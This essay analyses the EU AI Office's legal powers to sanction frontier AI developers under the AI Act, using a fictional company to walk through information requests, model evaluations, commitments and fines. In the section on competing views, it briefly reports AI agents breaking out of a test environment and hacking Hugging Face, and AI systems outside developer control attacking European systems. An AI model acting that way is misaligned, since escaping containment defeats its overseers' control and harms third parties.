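# Can the EU AI Office credibly sanction American and Chinese developers of frontier AI models?

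## The AI Office, the companies it supervises and what makes a sanction credible

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those used in ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Its authority comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Most of the Act covers AI systems in particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and national authorities do much of the enforcement there. Chapter V covers the underlying models. Only the Commission can enforce that chapter, and it has been able to impose fines under it since 2 August 2026.

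American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the most advanced models, so the chapter's force depends largely on whether they expect the EU to punish breaches.

### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, some months before the AI Act became law. That decision placed the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. The Office works under the department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal processes, and its first officials already worked in the department. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, "AI Office" means a function of the Commission, and every reference to the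 Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission.

The Commission, not the AI Office, fines providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on these models, but requires it to entrust the work to the Office, which investigates, evaluates models and helps prepare the decision. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

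This matters because the Commission is a political body. It has one member from each of the 27 member states, and it also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, including with the home governments of companies it might fine. By contrast, Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that national data protection authorities in principle enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that the law makes them independent of their governments. No comparable safeguard protects a completed AI Office investigation from a commissioner who wants to avoid a dispute with Washington. However, a fine from the Commission carries the weight of the whole institution, which a small independent agency might lack.

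The Office must also promote AI. Under its founding decision, its tasks include supporting the accelerated development and use of "trustworthy AI" and contributing to the EU's competitiveness. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and, judging by their names, only two of them, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", deal mainly with rules. The others cover research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The AI Safety unit oversees the most advanced models. The Office has more than 125 staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number in the unit that evaluates models at 36.

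### Which models and which companies

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can integrate into many products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission uses the amount of training computation as a proxy. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The threshold is not decisive, since a narrow model above it may fall outside the definition and a very general model below it may still qualify.

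The Act then singles out models with systemic risk. In essence, this is a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through everything people build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A Commission notice of August 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

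According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has advanced capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A computation threshold is awkward to apply because the Commission usually has to ask the developer for the figure.

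A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, wherever the company has its headquarters. A Chinese laboratory that offers its model as a free download can therefore be a provider, as can an American company that sells subscriptions.

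The main American providers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok). The best-known Chinese providers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). The only European company that regularly appears in such lists is Mistral AI of Paris. Marcelin, writing for members of the European Parliament, gave OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models.

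### What a provider has to do

Article 53 sets out the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model:

- Keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
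- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of the mining of their works.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information public. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk, which matters for the Chinese laboratories because many of them publish their weights.

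Article 55 adds further obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

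Breaches of one set of duties are much easier for an outsider to spot than breaches of the other. Anyone can check whether a company has put a training summary on its website, but it takes expert judgement to decide whether the company has "mitigated" the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon. Words like "adequate" and "state of the art" also leave plenty of room to argue. An enforcer can win a case over a missing summary and still struggle to enforce the duties that matter most for safety.

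The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary document that sets out practical steps for compliance. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. Providers that don't sign are still bound by the duties and must show the Commission some other adequate means of complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

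### From duties to enforcement

The rules for models arrived in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the first three of these dates. It omits the last, which stands in the Act's transitional provisions:

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties in Articles 53 and 55 start to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin.
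- 2 August 2027: models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. During that time the Office held informal exchanges with them, which the European Commission's FAQ on the change of August 2026 calls technical compliance dialogues. Providers supplied information, and the Office pressed them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

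The extra time for older models is probably not a large loophole for frontier AI, because developers replace their best models quickly. Even OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, came out a few days after the cut-off, so the delay mostly covers models that few people would still call advanced.

### When a threat of sanctions is credible

A sanction is credible here if a company expects the penalty for a breach to be likely and severe enough to affect its decisions. Because credibility depends on what the company expects, an authority can be credible before it has fined anyone and can lose credibility without any change in the law. A threat of sanctions is credible only if five conditions hold.

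1. The authority has the legal power to punish. Between August 2025 and August 2026 the Commission did not. A provider that ignored Article 55 in those months was breaking the law, and the Commission had no power to fine it.

2. The authority can detect a breach and prove it. Imagine a developer that reports having tested its model for help with biological weapons and having found nothing worrying, when in fact it ran the tests so lightly that they could hardly have found anything. If nobody at the authority can rerun the tests or see the records, the report stands.

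3. The authority is willing to act. In 2016 the Commission had grounds to fine Spain and Portugal for breaching the EU's limits on budget deficits. It recommended a fine of zero.

4. The authority can make the penalty bite. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has a good example from another industry. An EU directive restricts toxic metals in cars and requires recyclable parts, and it had hardly any effect on American car makers, because, as Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, notes, they sold virtually no cars in the EU. Exclusion from a market is no threat to a company that has no business there.

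5. The penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. If skipping a month of safety tests is worth €200 million to a company and the fine would be €50 million, the company can treat the fine as a fee, even if it is certain to pay.

Power, proof, willingness and the ability to collect together determine how probable a penalty is. The size of the penalty then has to make up for whatever improbability is left. If *p* is the probability that a breach ends in an effective penalty, *F* the cost of that penalty and *G* the gain from the breach, a company that cares only about money complies when

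*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the legal power is certain, but the company sees a 50% chance that a violation is detected and proved, a 50% chance that the Commission then acts, and a 50% chance that the penalty then takes effect. That makes *p* one eighth, so the penalty has to cost the company more than eight times the gain to deter it. Moderate doubts at each step together make the threat weak.

This is a crude model. The steps influence one another, since better evidence also raises the chance of action when a commissioner who hesitates over a weak case may well approve a strong one. The cost *F* can include much more than the fine, such as lost European sales if the Commission orders a model off the market, or customers who leave because of a public finding. Some companies will also comply for reasons unrelated to expected penalties. But the model shows why an assessment of the AI Office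 has to consider more than the 3% ceiling on fines and the number of staff.

The Office's ability to enforce its rules also affects the EU's influence outside Europe. Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when global companies find it easier to follow them everywhere than to run separate versions of their products. One of her conditions for this is regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can produce rules and enforce them effectively. She argues that a large market gives a regulator only potential power. Companies adjust when non-compliance has consequences, which requires a regulator with the expertise and resources to enforce its rules and the authority to impose sanctions, in particular by shutting offenders out of the market. Without these, a state "cannot effectively exert authority over market participants",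 at home or abroad. Her example is the fast-growing Asian economies, whose markets were expanding well before their institutions could enforce rules on a global scale. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, she described such capacity as something a state has to choose to build. In *Exporting Standards* she rated the EU's capacity as high overall but uneven, and most extensive in areas such as trade and competition policy, where the Commission has decades of practice. Supervising frontier AI models is new work, and the Commission's record in competition law does not show that it can do it.

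## What the AI Office can legally do to a model provider

Suppose that a fictional American company, Larkfield, sells a model with systemic risk across the EU. It has an annual turnover of €20 billion, and it released the model in March 2026, too late to get the extra time to comply that older models have. The AI Office hears a rumour that several hundred Larkfield employees can copy the model's weights without anyone else's approval. A thief with the weights could run the model without Larkfield's safeguards. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, so if the rumour is true, Larkfield is probably breaking the law.

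The Commission's options come from Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act, and from its own procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. They range from talking with the provider to fining it, and the Commission can skip some of the steps in between.

### How a case starts

The AI Office can start investigating Larkfield without a complaint. Recital 162 of the Act envisages investigations on the Office's own initiative, in response to its monitoring results, or at the request of a national authority. Under Article 88, a national authority can make such a request only where necessary and proportionate to help with its own tasks.

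Companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain. If a Danish firm runs a customer-service product on Larkfield's model, it can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Article 89 requires the firm to name a contact at Larkfield, describe the facts, and explain which provisions it thinks Larkfield has infringed and why. A Danish security researcher who has no product built on the model has no equivalent channel, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Customers are poorly placed to report security breaches, because they see the model's answers but don't know who can copy its weights. The most likely informant is an employee, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and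 Meta systems* mentions an anonymous whistleblower tool for eligible professionals.

The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, advises the Office. Under Article 90 it may also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The 2025 rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all the seats are filled. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then use its powers, but it doesn't have to. If it does, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

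### Talking first

The Office would probably begin by talking to Larkfield. In its FAQ on enforcement powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Officials would ask who can access the model's weights, how the company logs copying, and what it would do about a theft. The Act also lets the Office open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures.

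Larkfield can refuse a dialogue with the AI Office, and Article 101 does not list refusal among the grounds for a fine. Refusing would probably just lead the Office to send its formal request sooner.

Larkfield may also avoid a fine if it tells the Office a misleading half-truth in an informal meeting, because Article 101, on its most natural reading, attaches the fine for misleading information to formal requests. For AI systems that the Office supervises, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds a rule under which a company may ignore a simple request for information but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Omnibus did not add a similar rule for models.

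### Demanding information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. It could ask Larkfield for a list of everyone with access to the weights, the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and records of past security incidents. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the possible fines. Larkfield's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

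The main legal limit on the Commission's demands for information is necessity. If the Commission wanted to know who can copy the weights, Larkfield would have a good objection to a demand for five years of staff email. That the answer contains trade secrets would be a weak objection, because Article 91 has no exception for them. The Commission must keep any trade secrets it receives confidential.

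What happens if Larkfield refuses to answer? Lawfare gives the maximum fine for refusing information or access as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The text of Article 101 contradicts this. It applies the same 3% ceiling to all four things it punishes:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
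- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance guide, lists a penalty tier of 1% or €7.5 million under that article for misleading information. The Omnibus applies that tier to companies that mislead the AI Office about an AI system.

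For Larkfield, the difference is between a maximum fine of €200 million and one of €600 million, and it also affects the incentive to cooperate. If the maximum fine were 1% for refusing to answer and 3% for the underlying breach, a company with something serious to hide would often do well to refuse and pay. With a single ceiling, the Commission can fine the refusal as heavily as the breach, so refusing is no longer obviously cheaper. The Commission must still match each fine to the gravity and duration of the offence, though, and it might well treat a late reply as less serious than stolen weights.

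The Commission can fine Larkfield for refusing, but it is unclear whether it can also impose a penalty for each day the refusal continues. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, and so do the procedural rules on time limits, but Article 101 grants only the power to fine. For AI systems, the Omnibus does provide daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, so a company that refuses to hand over its files faces more pressure over its chatbot than over the underlying model.

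### Testing the model

If Larkfield replies that only 20 people can access the weights, and the Office cannot verify this from the paperwork, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. That article allows an evaluation when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In either case, it must consult the Board but does not need its agreement.

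The Act mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let one program use another) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural rules go much further. The Commission can ask for access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that Larkfield's own employees have, and possibly more. It can specify how fast the connection must be, and it can make Larkfield switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, since the company could use that information to prepare for the tests.

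In Larkfield's case, the most useful access would be to the hosting infrastructure, since the evaluators could check whether an ordinary employee's account reaches the weights. It is doubtful whether they could also inspect the locks and guards at a data centre in Texas. Article 55 covers the security of the hardware, but Article 92 gives the Commission power to evaluate a model, and the procedural rules list only technical forms of access. The access must also be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. In an evaluation of who can copy the weights, the Commission would struggle to justify demanding its own copy, and Larkfield could fairly point out that another copy makes theft more likely.

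The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, choosing them from the Scientific Panel, from a standing list or through a public tender. It has to consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with Larkfield or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Larkfield can object to an expert and give its reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

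If Larkfield refuses access, the Commission can fine it under the same 3% ceiling. It has no power to take the access by force.

### Inspections and interviews

In a case about a model, the AI Office cannot search a company's offices unannounced, as competition officials sometimes do. Articles 88 to 94 give it no power to enter premises or interview staff, and neither do the procedural rules.

Under the Digital Omnibus, AI Office officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for oral explanations. These powers apply only to the AI systems that the Office supervises, chiefly systems that a company builds on its own model and systems that form part of the largest online platforms. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. The Office needs a judge's authorisation where national law requires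 it.

Larkfield's own chatbot would normally be such a system. If the Office suspected a breach involving the chatbot, it could inspect Larkfield's Dublin office. The Omnibus allows it to use what it finds for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to include a case about the model. But officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, so Larkfield could challenge one that used the chatbot as a pretext. The inspection power also applies only within the EU, and the people who know about Larkfield's security are probably in California.

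### Requiring changes, or taking the model off the market

If the evaluation confirms the rumour, the Commission will want Larkfield to fix its security, but the wording of Article 93 complicates this. One clause lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there). The clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty, so the Commission cannot use it to enforce that duty.

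The Commission can demand better security only through its power to request "mitigation measures". It can use that power only after an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. So even if Larkfield's own documents show that hundreds of people can copy the weights, the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can demand tighter controls.

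Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The only condition is the general one that a measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Under a literal reading, the Commission could request withdrawal on less evidence than it needs to request better access controls. I doubt that a court would accept this. A withdrawal would hurt Larkfield and every European business that relies on the model, and under the principle of proportionality the Commission would normally need a good explanation of why a milder measure would not be enough.

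The Act calls all of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. If Larkfield keeps selling the model, Articles 88 to 94 do not let the Commission carry out the measure itself by switching the model off.

The procedural rules let the Commission act faster in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This would be the obvious power to use if someone were copying Larkfield's weights.

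The power to order interim measures may be the easiest to attack in court, because Articles 88 to 94 do not mention it. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but Larkfield's lawyers would argue that a temporary ban is too serious to introduce through procedural rules. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, and that the rules only settle how it does so in an emergency. Larkfield's argument looks stronger if the Commission fines a company for disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 covers only measures "requested under Article 93".

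### Settling the case with commitments

Larkfield might prefer to offer commitments during a structured dialogue over corrective measures. It could promise to limit access to the weights to 20 named people, require two of them to approve every copy, and pay for an outside audit twice a year. The Commission may then make the promises binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This option covers only models with systemic risk and promises that address such a risk, so a company cannot use it to resolve a failure to publish its training summary.

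Lawfare compares the procedure to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the rules. This could suit both sides. Larkfield would avoid a fine and an official statement, visible to its customers, that its security was inadequate. The Commission would get the problem fixed in months, whereas a contested fine could take years. But the Commission would also give up the chance to establish what "adequate" security means, and other providers may conclude that if their security is weak, they will at worst have to promise to improve it.

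If Larkfield then breaks its commitments, Article 101 provides no separate ground for fining it, although the Omnibus makes breaking a binding commitment punishable in its own right for AI systems. The procedural rules let the Commission reopen the case if a company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The Commission could then fine Larkfield for the original breach, or argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure.

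### The fine, the defence and the Court

The Commission can fine a company for a breach without first requesting any measures. The omission of Article 55 from the first clause of Article 93 is therefore less serious than it looks, because the Commission can still fine a company for weak security under Article 101.

To do so, it opens proceedings and sends Larkfield its preliminary findings. Larkfield has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for an extension. For other measures, Article 94 applies the general safeguards of EU product law. These entitle a company to be told the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, to have at least ten working days to present its case before the measure is taken.

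Larkfield also receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file on Larkfield's behalf, but they may not pass the contents on to the company. Neither Larkfield nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers, if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence. This exception would matter to the Danish customer that complained about Larkfield and still depends on its model.

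The Commission has to show that Larkfield broke a rule intentionally or negligently. This is fairly simple if Larkfield refused to provide information, because the Commission can show that the deadline passed and the documents did not arrive. A cybersecurity case is much harder, because the two sides would dispute whether Larkfield's controls were "adequate". Larkfield would bring evidence that its controls were no worse than its competitors' and that nobody had stolen anything. The Commission would have to explain what a careful developer would have done with the facts available at the time, and why Larkfield's controls fell short of that. Negligence would probably be easier to show, since a company of this size can hardly claim that it never thought about people stealing its weights.

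The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting a fine, and must keep it proportionate. The ceiling for Larkfield is €600 million. The alternative ceiling of €15 million applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million, which could include a young laboratory with a very capable model and few paying customers.

Delay does not help the company much. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and a request for information, a request for access or even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in total. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close the proceedings by a formal decision. If a downstream company's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission has to let that company comment first.

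Larkfield can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can review all Commission decisions under the Act (Recital 169). The Court can uphold or annul a decision, such as an order to give access to a model, but only if the decision is a fine can it also change the amount. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, so Larkfield would have to ask the Court separately for a suspension. The limitation period for imposing the fine stops running while the case is pending.

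### What signing the Code changes

All of this applies to Larkfield whether or not it signed the Code of Practice, but signing affects how closely the Office says it will scrutinize the company. According to Lawfare, the Commission promised signatories increased trust in its 2025 guidelines, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed.

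This is a matter of policy, and each request must still meet the necessity test, so the Commission could not send Meta excessive requests simply because it did not sign the Code. The Act itself also gives signatories an advantage, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing also has a drawback, because the Office monitors whether signatories keep to the Code. If Larkfield signed, officials could check its conduct against specific security commitments, which are more definite than the word "adequate", and a clear departure from them would be useful evidence of a breach of Article 55. A non-signatory gets more questions, but it can argue from the beginning about what counts as adequate. For a company that intends to comply, signing is probably still the better choice.

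### How the fines compare with other EU laws

The maximum fine for model providers is low by the standards of recent EU digital law. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online platforms, and the AI Act's own rules on prohibited practices all allow fines at a higher percentage of turnover.

| Rules | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide annual turnover | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% (or €15 million, if higher) | Commission |
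| AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% (or €35 million, if higher) | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| DSA, largest platforms and search engines | 6% | Commission |
| GDPR | 4% | National data protection authorities |

So Larkfield could be fined up to €600 million for leaving a frontier model open to theft, half the €1.2 billion it could face if it were a large platform that broke the DSA. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare calculates that 3% of turnover would still exceed €9 billion.

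According to Lawfare, central enforcement is an advantage over the GDPR, which 27 national authorities share the work of enforcing. Critics say some of those authorities have too few resources and apply the law inconsistently. Under central enforcement, a model provider cannot benefit from a lenient regulator in the country where it has its European office. But if the Commission decides not to act against a provider, no national authority can fine that provider for the same breach of the model rules.

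## Four views on whether the threat of sanctions is credible

The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which advises AI companies, writes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that how the AI Office will use its powers is "difficult to predict". The European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency have pressed for strong enforcement, while the Office prefers to talk to companies first. Observers hold roughly four views on how seriously companies should take the threat of sanctions, and some hold more than one.

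### Dialogue first, with the powers in reserve

The Commission has made its case in scattered statements, which together suggest an argument like this:

1. Most of the companies that matter are trying to comply. They have signed the Code of Practice and are carrying it out.
2. Officials can learn more, and get problems fixed sooner, by talking to a cooperative company than by opening a case against it.
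3. A company that refuses to cooperate knows that the Office can move on to formal requests, evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the market.
4. So companies have good reason to fix problems while they are still only talking, and the Office will rarely need to go further.

If this is right, years without a fine would be no sign of weakness.

The Commission's FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says that "in one important way, nothing changes" when those powers arrive in August 2026. The Office would continue its dialogues and, if anything, intensify them. A Commission official also spoke of "constructive dialogue" to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission also promises more predictability and less paperwork to companies that signed the Code.

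The Commission also seems to treat dialogue as a substitute for formal demands. The Office left some developers out of its first requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

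Scholars of regulation have defended this approach for decades. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite picture enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and the harshest penalties at the top. A regulator should start at the bottom, and it can do most of its work there because companies know about the penalties above. The Office may also learn more through informal contact. An engineer at Larkfield, the fictional company with the poorly guarded weights, might mention in an informal meeting that the access logs are a mess, whereas a lawyer answering a formal request will give the Office only what it asked for.

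However, an absence of fines is equally consistent with an Office that nobody fears. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid works only if the regulator escalates when a company stalls, and the AI Office has not yet escalated to the top. To tell whether companies fear the Office, an outsider would need to know what they changed because of the dialogues, which the Commission holds largely in private.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded with "silence". One day after Soares's article appeared, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission may have been doing what it says it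 does, but other developers could have learned almost nothing from it.

Dialogue also depends on what the company chooses to disclose. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained about one incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Benifei doesn't work for the AI Office, which may have known earlier. If it didn't, a year of dialogue had failed to get the Office prompt warning of the kind of incident the dialogue was meant to cover.

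### Early and visible use of the powers

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the Office has to earn its credibility and has only a short time to do so. In Lawfare in May 2026, he argues that companies decide how much to spend on compliance by watching the regulator, most closely at the beginning, when they have little else to go on. If nobody challenges a shortcut in those first months, it becomes accepted practice. Companies will therefore learn to ignore the Office's powers if it doesn't use them early.

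Christoph's main evidence is the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year. Christoph writes that platforms that might have treated the law as a formality still took it seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

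Christoph wants the Office to routinely send information requests to every signatory of the Code, which would reveal gaps early without singling anyone out. He would make it obvious that companies outside the Code get more questions, to give Meta a reason to join. He would also turn promises made in dialogue into binding commitments. If the talks yield only vague assurances, he expects companies to conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them. He isn't asking for quick fines, and his disagreement with the Commission is mostly about how formal and visible its first steps should be. By his standard, the Office's start was mixed, because it sent requests within weeks but only to some developers, which it didn't name.

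The DSA evidence is weaker than Christoph suggests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) describes a study of posts from 2023 and 2024, the years of the early proceedings. The study found no overall decline in harmful content after the DSA took effect, though some platforms improved. Harmful content is a rough measure of compliance, since a platform can obey the law and still carry a lot of it, but the study suggests that opening cases is not enough to change what users see. The Centre argues that platforms slip back into old habits when scrutiny fades. That supports steady enforcement, not just a burst of activity in the first six months.

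Others go further than Christoph. In July 2026, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the whole system's credibility depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament (MEPs) as signatories of what appears to be the same letter. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the July letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the message on record before the first decisions so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after the fact.

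In November 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, the body of national leaders that sets the EU's political direction. Russell joined them, as did the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. As Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises it, the signatories believe that systemic risk changed drastically during the year. The newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had become dangerously good at cyberattacks, and AI systems outside their developers' control had attacked European computer systems. They want three things:

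- The Commission should follow up its information requests with the full sequence of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.
- The EU should build the capacity to check what developers report, for example about computing use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.
- The EU should support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

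The signatories also argue that this would benefit European companies. Axel Voss, a German MEP, gave one possible reason in 2024, when he wrote that European companies have to build responsibly on foreign models whose workings they can't see. The signatories addressed the European Council, which has no part in enforcing the AI Act, apparently because they think the Commission needs political support from national governments before it will act.

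The best reply to this camp is that losing the first case would do more harm than bringing it late. No court has yet ruled on what the Act's vaguer words, such as "adequate", require of a frontier developer. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) notes that officials have little experience to draw on and that scientists don't agree on how to prevent harm at scale. If the Commission imposed a fine too hastily and the Court annulled it, every developer would learn that the duty was weaker than it looked.

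Haste could also skew which cases the Office chooses. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She worries that hacking incidents will lead the whole Office to focus on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights and wider harm to society. Touzet would start with the few developers of the most capable models, perhaps on cyber risks, but she too warns against ignoring biological risks just because there has been no visible incident yet.

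These are good reasons to be careful with early fines, but much weaker reasons to avoid early requests for information. The Commission can send those requests without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and it is unlikely to lose a court case over them.

### Too few people who know enough

Voss has criticised the Office's capacity almost since it opened. He helped negotiate the AI Act and belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, so his complaints are harder to dismiss as opposition politics. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, December 2024), he called the Office "massively understaffed" and wanted more than 200 people in its two main enforcement units within a year. He also complained that companies had waited months for a template for their training summaries, and that the Commission had opened its consultation on prohibited uses of AI only three months before those rules applied.

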